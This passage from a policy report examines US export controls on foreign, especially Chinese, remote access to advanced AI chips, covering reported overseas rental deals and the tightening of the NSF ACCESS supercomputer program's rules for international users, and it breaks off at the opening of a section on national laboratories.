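The proposal would have required a report whenever a foreign person did business with a provider to train a large AI model that might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report would have included the customer's name, address, telephone number and IP address, according to the technology news site FedScoop. Morrison Foerster warned that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model, because BIS left the technical criteria for the Secretary of Commerce to publish later. A general-purpose model that writes software can usually help write malicious software too, so the reference to cyber activity might have excluded very few models.

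The Secretary could also have prohibited providers from serving particular customers. Without such a prohibition, a provider could have kept renting to a Chinese customer after identifying it and filing any report due. When Shenzhen University bought computing through Yunda Technology, for example, Yunda would probably have had to verify, as a foreign reseller, that the university was its customer. The identification and reporting duties would not have stopped the sale, and $28,000 of computing is far too little to train a large model. A Malaysian company renting out its own chips would have had no duties, because it was neither an American provider nor a reseller of one.

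The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, had already objected to rules of this kind. Its comments responded to BIS's October 2023 question about cloud customers, not to the January proposal. SIIA supported protecting national security but warned that new duties could duplicate or conflict with existing regulations and executive orders, and could damage the standing of American cloud companies abroad. The concern about duplication was reasonable, since the two executive orders and the chip rules were all leading toward customer checks for different purposes. The commercial concern is harder to assess. Foreign customers who disliked the checks could have moved to providers outside the United States, but those providers would still have needed chips, and American law applied to most of the best ones.

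BIS took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Reuters published its review that August, and it does not appear to have issued one since. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not cover his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks.

In April 2024 members of the House introduced the first version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the Commerce Department power to regulate remote access to American technology. The House passed it in September, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended, and a new version followed in 2025.

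## Chinese companies rent from data centers in third countries, 2025 to 2026

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. It became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, after the title of the official notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration had dropped the rule by May 15, the deadline for complying with most of it. Chinese companies kept renting chips in Southeast Asia and Japan under the 2023 controls, with only some new BIS guidance to discourage them.

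### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed

Under the 2023 controls, an exporter could ship H100s to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia without a license. The new rule required a license worldwide, then relaxed that requirement by country, according to its text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies based in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive unlimited chips there. BIS would normally refuse licenses for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. For all other countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, it would normally approve licenses until the country reached a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and refuse them beyond the cap. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a country could double its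 cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the cap. A customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS added together the orders of all companies with the same ultimate parent, so a company could not raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries. Companies with a parent in China could not use the exemption.

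Large data center operators could apply for advance approval as "validated end users". An operator approved for a single country could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there by 2027. Operators from the United States and the 18 allies could get approval to build almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau, but they could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s, for example, could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

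The rule regulated remote use mainly through conditions on these operators. An approved operator could not rent out chips to train the most advanced closed models for a company based outside the allied group unless BIS authorized it. Buyers in the allied countries had to make a similar promise before receiving chips. The restriction covered only models whose developers kept the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) private and whose training took more computing than matching the best openly published model would. Operators could still rent out chips for smaller training runs and for inference (running a trained model).

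A Malaysian operator that bought its chips under the small-order exemption made no promise about remote customers, so it could apparently have rented 1,700 H100s to a Chinese developer as long as it broke none of the existing end-use rules. Jacobs's TechSpot article *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* describes overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation of the Diffusion Rule, but the rule's text is narrower.

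The rule also gave BIS a way to regulate some rentals without treating computing as an export. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and warned cloud providers about training such models for companies based outside the allied group. The customer would probably want to take the finished weights to its own country, and if it did so without a license, the provider might have aided a violation. Because the export would be the weights and not the computing, the warning could have applied even to a data center in Virginia, where no chip had been exported.

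### Why the rule was dropped

Cloud companies objected strongly. Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) called the plan "highly complex and wildly overbroad" and argued that the United States had become the leader in technology by regulating it lightly. Oracle builds data centers abroad, so it had a commercial interest. But the rule also drew considerable pushback from American allies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, for example, were in the capped group.

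BIS announced in mid-May that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. The agency said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Its objections were mainly to the caps and the paperwork, but it also dropped the limits on model training for remote customers. The formal rescission came in the November 2026 rule.

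According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, the administration seemed to prefer negotiating with one country at a time, and BIS's licenses for the Middle East and other destinations usually barred companies based in China from using the chips, either physically or virtually. This qualifies Tan's statement that BIS had not historically used license conditions to restrict foreign data centers. But BIS can attach conditions only to licenses it issues, and ordinary buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Japan did not need a license. Most of the large rentals that the press reported over the next year and a half were in those countries.

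### The guidance of May 2025

BIS published new guidance on May 13, as it dropped the rule. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS updated its earlier advisory opinions. It said that access to advanced chips for AI training could enable military-intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries, and explained when companies might need a license because of this risk.

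A license may be required to sell chips to a cloud provider when the seller knows the provider will use them to train models for a company based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. A change of use at a data center that already has the chips may also require one, since BIS can treat the change as a transfer within the country. In both cases, the requirement also depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

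That second condition makes the guidance much narrower than a ban on rental. If an operator in Jakarta trains a medical model for a company in Shanghai, the chip seller needs a license under this guidance only if it knows of a prohibited use, even if it knows who the customer is. The guidance also does not cover inference.

The Mondaq analysis concludes that training a model for a Chinese company is a "red flag" rather than a violation in itself. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter has to look into before going ahead. The seller in the Jakarta example would have to ask what the model was for, and BIS says a company may not deliberately avoid finding out. If the answers were satisfactory, the sale could proceed.

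Another law-firm note, Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, goes a little further and says that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. That is true in that no exporter can now claim to be unaware of the general risk. But knowledge requires at least a high probability, and a general warning about Chinese AI training hardly establishes that for a particular medical model.

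The guidance also limits support by "US persons", which include American citizens and companies. They may need a license for any service or work that they know may assist AI training for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, again if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The restriction could cover an American engineer who keeps a cluster running in Jakarta, or an American cloud company that rents out chips in Virginia. It is based on Section 744.6, which BIS had raised with a cloud company in 2009 and now connected specifically to AI training.

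BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. This threat may deter a data center operator that depends on Nvidia more than a fine would, because listing could cut off its supply of chips. Under separate guidance, exporters were to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review (2026). A 10-megawatt site can power several thousand H100s.

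### From the chip maker to the Chinese customer

A Chinese customer that rents chips abroad usually has no contract with Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which builds them into racks and sells the racks to a cloud operator. The operator may own its building or lease space and electricity from a data center owner. The operator then rents the computing power to the customer.

Sometimes one company has two of these roles, and a tenant may itself be a cloud company. ByteDance was the largest customer of DayOne, a Singapore data center owner, in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025). Oracle was planning to lease DayOne buildings on the Indonesian island of Batam for its own cloud business. DayOne's customer relationship with ByteDance shows that ByteDance uses a lot of data center space in the region, but not which chips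 are in that space.

A server seller's knowledge of the final customer matters under the 2023 controls, and it varies from deal to deal. The seller may know only that its buyer runs a cloud business, or it may itself have found the final customer.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there. Malaysia's government was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Carrying a very large training set can be faster than sending it over a network. The chips stay in Malaysia either way, so the rules on chips apply in the same way.

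### INF Tech in Indonesia

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced Nvidia chips from their first sale to their Chinese user. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a total of 2,304. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts.

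Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres found INF Tech as a customer, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*. Aivres, the server seller, therefore knew who would use the chips, so the case is a good test of the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. INF Tech said it did no military work and followed American export rules.

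According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Aivres's parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. But Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States and was not an export, and the shipment to Indonesia did not go to Inspur.

Tan doubts that a rental of this size matters much. He says 2,300 Blackwell chips can fine-tune an advanced model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. He may be right about the largest models of 2026, but he understates what a skilled developer can do. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which together have less than half the TPP of the INF Tech cluster.

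### Tencent and ByteDance

The larger deals involve China's biggest internet companies. In December 2025, according to Tan, Tencent arranged to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company, under a contract worth $1.2 billion. He considers such rentals "perfectly legal" under the law as it stood in May 2026. Japan was one of the 18 allies under the Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed unlimited chip exports there but required the provider to get permission before using them to train a top closed model for Tencent.

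ByteDance has rented H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator founded in late 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two companies planned to add about 500 Blackwell racks with some 36,000 B200s. The new hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time.

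ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research outside China and to serve its customers worldwide. Aolani said that it followed all export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim on them. Nvidia said the rules allowed such clouds "by design". Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that ByteDance had apparently made its first payments and was considering another 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. It also reports that BIS was "on board", but it quotes only Nvidia. Shipments to Malaysia did not usually need a license, so the lack of an objection from BIS does not imply approval.

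People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models partly in Singapore and Malaysia, as Jacobs recounts. The shift had been under way since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought many Nvidia chips before the bans. The news site The Information later reported that DeepSeek was also using thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips inside China. If so, part of its domestic supply was illegal, but using the chips there was not remote access.

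More recently, the Financial Times reported that Nscale, a British cloud company, had about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, and that Tencent would use 6,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes the report and labels it a rumor.

The table gives the aggregate TPP of the reported deals. It uses the National Law Review's approximate figures of 36,000 TPP for a B200 and 54,000 for a B300, and counts each GB300 as one B300.

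| Customer | Operator | Place | Chips | Reported value | Aggregate TPP | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell | About $100 million for the racks | 83 million | In use |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | Not given | 15,000 B200 | $1.2 billion contract | 540 million | Deal made |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Over $2.5 billion for hardware | 1,296 million | Planned |
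| ByteDance | Not given | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200 | Not given | 252 million | Under consideration |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | Part of about $3 billion in leases | 324 million | Planned |

The smallest deal is almost seven times the threshold of 12,000,000 that BIS set in November 2026. The companies' claims that these rentals were legal were reasonable at the time, since BIS had not yet explained how it interpreted the 2023 restriction. Under that interpretation, some of these shipments may have needed a license, depending on how much of each site the customer used.

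### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, is a more doubtful case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology. The Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers get around the export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that anyone had diverted the chips.

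If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, Megaspeed's business was much like Aolani's. It would still have needed a license if its ultimate parent was in China. If someone moved the chips to China, that was smuggling. The purchases alone do not show which happened, so the $2 billion cannot simply be added to the total for remote access.

### How much computing Chinese companies get abroad

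The five deals in the table add up to about 2.5 billion TPP, or nearly 160,000 H100s. Without the deals that were only planned or under consideration, the total falls to about 39,000 H100s. Neither number is an estimate of the whole market. Many rentals are never reported, and Tan says that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. But operators may never build some of the capacity they announce.

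China's domestic supply is also uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By outside estimates, Huawei's 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's TPP, so 200,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s. If all the reported rentals went ahead, they would roughly match Huawei's maximum output for 2025. They would also equal about 40 percent of the 400,000 H200s that, according to The Decoder, China approved for import in January 2026. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. Approval does not guarantee delivery, though, and Tan describes Beijing's response to American H200 sales as lukewarm.

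These comparisons leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the bans, chips from other Chinese designers, and smuggled hardware, so they probably overstate the size of rental relative to domestic supply. Some of the rented computing also serves users abroad. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, and a chip in Malaysia that makes videos for customers in Brazil adds little to the computing that ByteDance's engineers can use for training.

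But TPP may understate the value of the rented chips for training the largest models. A Blackwell rack tightly links 72 fast chips into one system, and the United States did not allow Blackwell exports to China. The evidence suggests that rental is a major source of advanced computing for a few large Chinese companies, but not that China gets most of its AI computing this way.

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before the United States could restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), published on November 12. By December 1, after the United States had introduced license requirements for five countries, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely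 Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

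## University supercomputers and the dispute over the ACCESS program, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can use American university supercomputers for free through ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) program. There is much less public information about who these researchers are than about the companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, where reporters can trace prices and quantities. In January 2026 the chairman of a House committee told NSF that Chinese military universities held login credentials for ACCESS, with a menu on the program's login page as his main evidence.

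### From registration to a running job

The teams of the Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem: Services & Support (ACCESS) program handle applications, user support and record-keeping for supercomputers run by universities and research centers, including the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and Texas A&M University. ACCESS owns no supercomputers. NSF committed $52 million over five years to the program and paid for many of the machines through separate awards to the centers.

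Under the allocation policies that ACCESS publishes, a researcher gets onto a machine roughly as follows:

1. The researcher registers for an ACCESS ID, which is a personal account, and usually confirms their identity by logging in through their own university.
2. A principal investigator applies for a project. The investigator must be a researcher or educator based in the United States, at graduate-student level or higher.
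3. ACCESS reviews the application, more strictly for larger requests, and awards the project credits. (The very largest projects apply for time on particular machines instead.)
4. The investigator exchanges credits for time on a chosen machine. The center that runs the machine can approve, change or decline the exchange.
5. The investigator adds collaborators, who may be students or colleagues outside the United States.
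6. The center gives each user an account on the machine, sometimes with a second login, and the user can start submitting jobs.

A professor in Ohio can therefore apply for a project and then add a colleague in Shanghai, who could not apply directly. The investigator must have a substantive role in the project and may not serve as a proxy, a rule meant to keep Americans from merely applying on behalf of foreign researchers. Applicants must also be prepared to publish their work.

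ACCESS publishes each project's title and abstract and the investigator's name and institution, but not the names of collaborators. An outsider reading the Ohio project's listing would therefore not learn that it had a member in Shanghai.

### The restrictions of autumn 2025

ACCESS first tightened its rules on identity. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025), published on September 24, required investigators to be affiliated with a US-based institution. It also required every user's email address to match the institution they claimed, which ruled out Gmail and Yahoo addresses. Existing allocations continued.

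It was unclear what this meant for collaborators abroad. The summary in ACCESS's *Announcements* (2025) required users as well as investigators to have a US affiliation, which would have excluded the colleague in Shanghai, but the full policies still allow such colleagues. In the minutes published as ACCESS's *2026-01-20* (2026), members of the program's executive council discussed a training course and concluded that they could not allow anyone who worked solely at a foreign institution to use the machines. Six weeks later they were deciding what to do about more than 700 international users.

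On September 30, 2025, NSF sent a directive to the centers whose machines it funds. According to ACCESS's *2025-09-30* (2025), they had to keep anyone associated with four US government lists off that equipment, effective immediately. In a notice dated October 1, ACCESS (2025) applied the same lists to its own users:

- the Entity List
- the list under Executive Order 14032, which names Chinese military and surveillance companies that Americans may not invest in
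- the Defense Department's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies
- the Defense Department's Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research

ACCESS already excluded users associated with state sponsors of terrorism, a category that does not include China. Some centers add their own restrictions.

NSF was using the Entity List in a new way. Under the export regulations, a listing restricted the items an organization could receive and did not clearly cover computing time. Because NSF was attaching a condition to its own grants, it could exclude a listed organization's staff from machines it had paid for without deciding whether computing time was an export.

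The rule depends on a person's institution, not their citizenship. A Chinese citizen studying at the University of Illinois can still use ACCESS. Under these lists, a researcher at an unlisted Chinese university can too. The notice does not define "associated with". The phrase plainly covers an employee of a listed university, but it is less clear whether it covers a former student or an occasional co-author.

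By the September 30 meeting, ACCESS had checked its users and removed eight because of their affiliations with institutions on the Entity List. The minutes do not name the institutions or their countries, or record whether any of the eight had run a job. The removals are still the best public evidence that people from listed institutions had been ACCESS users. They took place more than three months before Congress raised the matter.

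### The committee's letter

On January 15, 2026, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Brian Stone, NSF's interim director. Moolenaar said that the committee had used open sources to identify institutions with "approved accounts and login credentials" for ACCESS, and that many of them were Chinese institutions on US restricted lists (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

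He named the National University of Defense Technology, the military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its supercomputers. He also named all of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to China's arms industry, and several institutions that China's defense-industry agency helps run. One of these institutions was the University of Science and Technology of China, whose Suzhou institute had sought 500 servers with A100 chips in 2024. As evidence, the letter included an image of the ACCESS login page with Chinese universities in its menu and a caption calling them "Approved Identity Accounts".

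Moolenaar began his export-control argument with ACES, a Texas A&M machine that contains H100s and that researchers can reach through ACCESS. He argued that Chinese institutions with remote access to ACES "may be able to" run simulations or train models from China without obtaining either the chip or an export license, but he did not cite a case in which one had. He also raised the risk of deemed exports, though running a job does not count as one.

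Another complaint was that Chinese access was unfair to American researchers, because supercomputer time is scarce and they could not use any hours that went to a Chinese institution.

Moolenaar asked NSF to revoke the access of every listed institution immediately and to review all the others in China. He also requested three sets of information by February 6:

- a record of all Chinese entities with approved login credentials
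- a list of those approved to use computing resources, with the projects, allocations and centers involved
- an answer on whether any Chinese user had received access while an American was waiting for it

The second request shows that Moolenaar considered credentials and computing time separate matters and did not yet have evidence about computing time. The committee's summary of the letter, *Letter to the National Science Foundation on Chinese Access* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), states without qualification that the committee had identified numerous Chinese institutions "with ACCESS credentials".

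A reporter at the technology news site that first saw the letter then tried the login page. A search for "China" brought up dozens of Chinese academic institutions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions*. NSF did not immediately comment.

Within a week, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a brief that went further. *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources* (2026), by Jack Burnham, opened by suggesting that the United States might have paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research. Burnham wrote that the Seven Sons had "standing access" to the program and that Nextgov had verified the committee's findings, though he acknowledged that the extent of Chinese universities' access was unclear. Nextgov had verified that the names were in the menu, but whether a listing means that anyone has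 access depends on how the menu works.

### What the login menu shows

The web address in the letter's footnote shows that the menu belongs to CILogon, a service that lets people use their university username and password on research websites. Someone logging in to ACCESS picks an institution from the menu, and CILogon sends their browser to that institution's login page. The institution's login system, called an identity provider, checks the password and sends back a signed message confirming who the person is, so ACCESS never handles the password.

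Universities join a national federation, whose members agree on common technical standards and rules for identifying users, so that they do not have to arrange logins separately with every website. The American federation, InCommon, belongs to the university networking consortium Internet2. An international service called eduGAIN links the national federations, so that a university in one country can vouch for its users to a website in another. The eduGAIN online directory lists organizations "whose users should be able to access eduGAIN services".

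China's university federation, CARSI, became a full member of eduGAIN on May 24, 2019. CARSI grew from 22 universities to 563 over the following year, according to Peking University (2020), whose computer center started the federation. CARSI's *Full Membership* requires each full member to run an identity provider for its own users. A second Chinese federation, run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2020), joined eduGAIN in October 2020.

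A Chinese university can therefore appear in the login menus of websites around the world without applying to any of them. For example, the University of Jinan in eastern China appears in the menu of IA2, an Italian archive of astronomical data, but this does not mean that anyone in Jinan has requested anything from the archive.

Some American colleges are missing from the ACCESS menu even though their researchers are eligible, which also suggests that the menu is not a list of approved institutions. According to ACCESS's *2026-03-17* (2026), researchers at smaller colleges cannot log in with their college usernames because the colleges do not belong to Internet2, which charges a fee. A member of the allocations team explained in ACCESS's *2026-03-24* (2026) that the login page offers these researchers an ACCESS password instead.

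An institution's presence on the menu is evidence that it belongs to a login federation, but does not show whether anyone there has an account or an allocation. The table lists the other records needed to show that someone at a listed institution had used a machine.

| Record | What it would establish | Public evidence for listed institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the login menu | The university belongs to a login federation | The letter's screenshots and Nextgov's search |
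| ACCESS ID | Someone from the university registered | Eight users whom ACCESS had removed by September 30, 2025 |
| Place on a project | A US-based investigator added that person | None found |
| Account at a computing center | The center gave that person access to a machine | None found |
| Job record | That person used computing time | None found |

The minutes call the eight people "users", so some of them may have been on projects or run jobs. But no source shows that a listed institution used computing time through ACCESS. The program's records would probably show whether any of the eight had run jobs, since in March 2026 its metrics team could count about 1,300 people with Gmail and similar addresses who had done so in the previous year.

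The menu's design also limits what NSF could do in response to the letter. NSF cannot revoke the usernames and passwords behind a menu entry, because they belong to the university. ACCESS could hide the National University of Defense Technology from the menu, but that alone would do little, because the page offers an ACCESS password to people whose institution isn't listed. To keep someone off the machines, ACCESS has to refuse that person an ID or a place on a project, or the center has to refuse them an account.

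Moolenaar had identified a real weakness, although he was wrong about what the menu proved. Until autumn 2025, ACCESS's published restrictions on collaborators covered state sponsors of terrorism but not the Entity List, so an American investigator could have added a colleague from a listed Chinese university without breaking them. The letter mentions neither the new restrictions nor the eight removals.

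### NSF's new checks on international users

On February 19, 2026, NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to plan a new system for international users. ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026) reproduces the request. Investigators would have to declare any international users when applying, give their names and affiliations, justify including them and attest that they were eligible. ACCESS would verify their eligibility before approving the project. Investigators would recertify these users every year, and ACCESS would send NSF a list of them every six months.

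The council approved its plan on March 3. According to ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026), investigators would no longer add international collaborators themselves. They would send each person's details to the allocations team, which would review them and add the user. One member noted that the new rules covered everyone abroad, not only certain countries as before. NSF accepted the plan later that month.

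On May 5, Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China announced the outcome in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). It said that after "engagement" with the committee, NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and immediately closed their accounts. The statement did not give the number, name any institution or answer the question about computing time. By then, registering with a Gmail address was enough to make a user ineligible, so "ineligible users" does not necessarily mean that NSF had found more people from listed Chinese institutions.

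The committee described the reforms as already in place, but at least one important part, the framework for international users, had not launched by July 21. The allocations team was aiming to launch it at the end of that month, according to ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026). The council also expected NSF's wider ban on funded collaboration with restricted organizations, planned for October 1, to affect the program.

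The committee's statement lists four reforms: disclosure of international collaborators, certification that they have no ties to restricted entities, stronger verification and six-monthly reviews.

Disclosure should cover the simplest case, an investigator who openly wants to work with someone at a foreign university. But the council defined an international user as someone whose affiliation is exclusively foreign, so a visiting researcher with an Illinois email address would count as American. John Towns, who represents ACCESS's coordination office, said that many international visitors to Illinois kept such addresses for a long time. A visitor who has returned to China could therefore still look like a domestic user. Someone who takes a job abroad mid-project might also go unnoticed until the next renewal. NSF suggested that ACCESS might eventually stop investigators from adding international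 users they had not declared at the start, but it did not want this to delay the rest of the plan.

Certification gives investigators a reason to ask questions, since they have to vouch for the answers, but its reliability depends on what they know. An American chemist could sign the form in good faith without knowing that a co-author has a second appointment at a defense laboratory.

Staff check affiliations by hand instead of relying on the investigator's word. They use what the minutes call the CSL, apparently the Consolidated Screening List, which combines lists kept by the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. They need a separate check for the two Defense Department lists. Council members also worried about matching names, since lists may name the same institution differently. NSF asked for affiliations down to the sub-unit, which should help when a list names a laboratory but not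 its university. Tom Furlani, who represents the metrics team, suggested that NSF certify a list of allowed institutions.

The email rule also helps with verification, because a university address, unlike a Gmail address, is some evidence of where a person works. But ACCESS had not applied the rule to existing users. At the March 3 meeting, Bruno Abreu of the allocations team said it could disable the accounts of more than 700 international users right away, and asked whether that was good user support. Furlani replied that ACCESS did not owe anyone access and that users needed to verify who they were. The council made removing non-institutional addresses a condition of approving the plan. Two weeks later, ACCESS was preparing to email the people affected, give them a week, remind them and then close their accounts.

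Six-monthly reviews can catch changes after the first check, such as a collaborator moving to a listed university or BIS adding a university to the Entity List. But a review may come months after the change, and many simulations take only days. The reviews also cover only people ACCESS has recorded as international, so the former visitor with an Illinois address would not be reviewed. Shelley Knuth of the support team doubted that ACCESS could defend a system based on email addresses and a yearly check if a newspaper wrote about it.

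All four measures concern who the user is. Project reviewers and the investigator, who is supposed to know what collaborators are doing, are responsible for overseeing what the user runs. In 1985, NSF's director offered to rely on peer review and usage records when he was trying to avoid a ban based on nationality.

### The computing centers

ACCESS can approve or reject a user, but the centers control the machines. The centers also give some computing time, known as discretionary time, directly to people who never apply through ACCESS. At the March meeting, Towns asked how ACCESS could prevent a center from adding a user on its own. Nathan Tolbert of the allocations team answered that ACCESS could complain but not stop the center.

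The council disagreed about who would be to blame if that happened. Furlani thought the government would hold ACCESS responsible and might ask why it should fund a program that couldn't control its systems. Eric Adams of Purdue University, who chairs the centers' forum, replied that ACCESS had no systems and that the centers had to take their own precautions. He said ACCESS could shut off a user it found out about, but he called this a dangerous path.

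NSF's September 2025 directive placed a duty directly on the centers and covered discretionary users as well. In principle, both ACCESS and the center vet ACCESS users, while only the center vets discretionary users, though procedures differ among centers. Virginia Trueheart of TACC said that her center held investigators responsible for everyone on their projects and now ran a nightly audit for mismatches to report to ACCESS. TACC had already stopped accepting Gmail addresses. It publicized that change for two weeks before making it and at first received only about ten requests for help.

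To meet NSF's February request, ACCESS and the centers also had to agree on what counted as an active user account. Without a common definition, ACCESS could remove someone from its database while the person's account at a center stayed open.

Science gateways are another gap. A gateway is a website that runs calculations on a supercomputer for its visitors, often submitting all of their jobs through one shared account, so the center may see only the gateway's name. In September 2025 NSF's representatives and the council decided that gateways were not a problem because they gave users no direct access to the hardware. In February a cybersecurity specialist in ACCESS's operations team warned that the new rules would be hard to enforce on gateways. He said that if a gateway's users could not be identified, ACCESS might have to shut it down or make every visitor register, which would arguably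 defeat its purpose. The council left gateways out of the plan for the time being.

The reason given in September is weak because remote users of a supercomputer get the results of their calculations, not the hardware, and a gateway can deliver those results too. A gateway that offers only a fixed set of programs poses less risk, since a visitor could not use it to train their own model. However, a visitor from a listed university could still run any simulation the gateway provides, and the new checks would not identify the visitor.

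## National laboratories and limits on research collaboration, 2025 to 2026

The Department of Energy runs the US government's fastest supercomputers at some of its 17 national laboratories. Since early 2025, several Republicans in Congress have pressed the department to keep Chinese citizens out of these laboratories. They cite thousands of visits, approvals and joint papers, but these figures cover every kind of laboratory work, from battery chemistry to particle physics, and it is not known how many involved supercomputer use.

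### Time on an Energy Department supercomputer

The machines open to outside researchers include Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne in Illinois, and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley. The nuclear weapons laboratories have separate, classified computers for warhead simulations.

INCITE, a yearly competition, awards most of the computing time on Frontier and Aurora. A researcher at a foreign institution can lead an INCITE project but not an ACCESS project. NERSC mainly serves researchers whose work the Department of Energy already funds. Reviewers judge the proposed science, and the project leader names the people who will do the computing. Each of them then applies for an account and can work from anywhere.

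A foreign citizen also needs the laboratory's approval to access its sites, information or technology, and the laboratories count a remote account as access. For citizens of countries the department considers sensitive, including China, the laboratories also bring in counterintelligence staff or ask other agencies to search their records for the person's name.

The department vets university research separately from work at its laboratories. An office it set up in 2023 checks the people and institutions on grant proposals, while the laboratories use a "risk matrix" that sorts fields of technology by sensitivity. *Containment Breach*, a December 2025 report by Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes both systems. The committee considers the matrix largely advisory. A Chinese graduate student in Ohio who uses Perlmutter for a department-funded project could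 be subject to both systems.

Visiting a national laboratory, using its supercomputer and co-authoring a paper that relied on the machine are separate activities. A visitor may spend a week at Oak Ridge seeing equipment and talking to staff without opening an account on Frontier. Account holders may run very large calculations remotely. A co-author may have neither visited the laboratory nor used the computer if they supplied a crystal or a theory and an American colleague ran the simulation. A paper's acknowledgment of computer time is good evidence that someone on the project used the machine, but not that every author did.

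### What the access figures count

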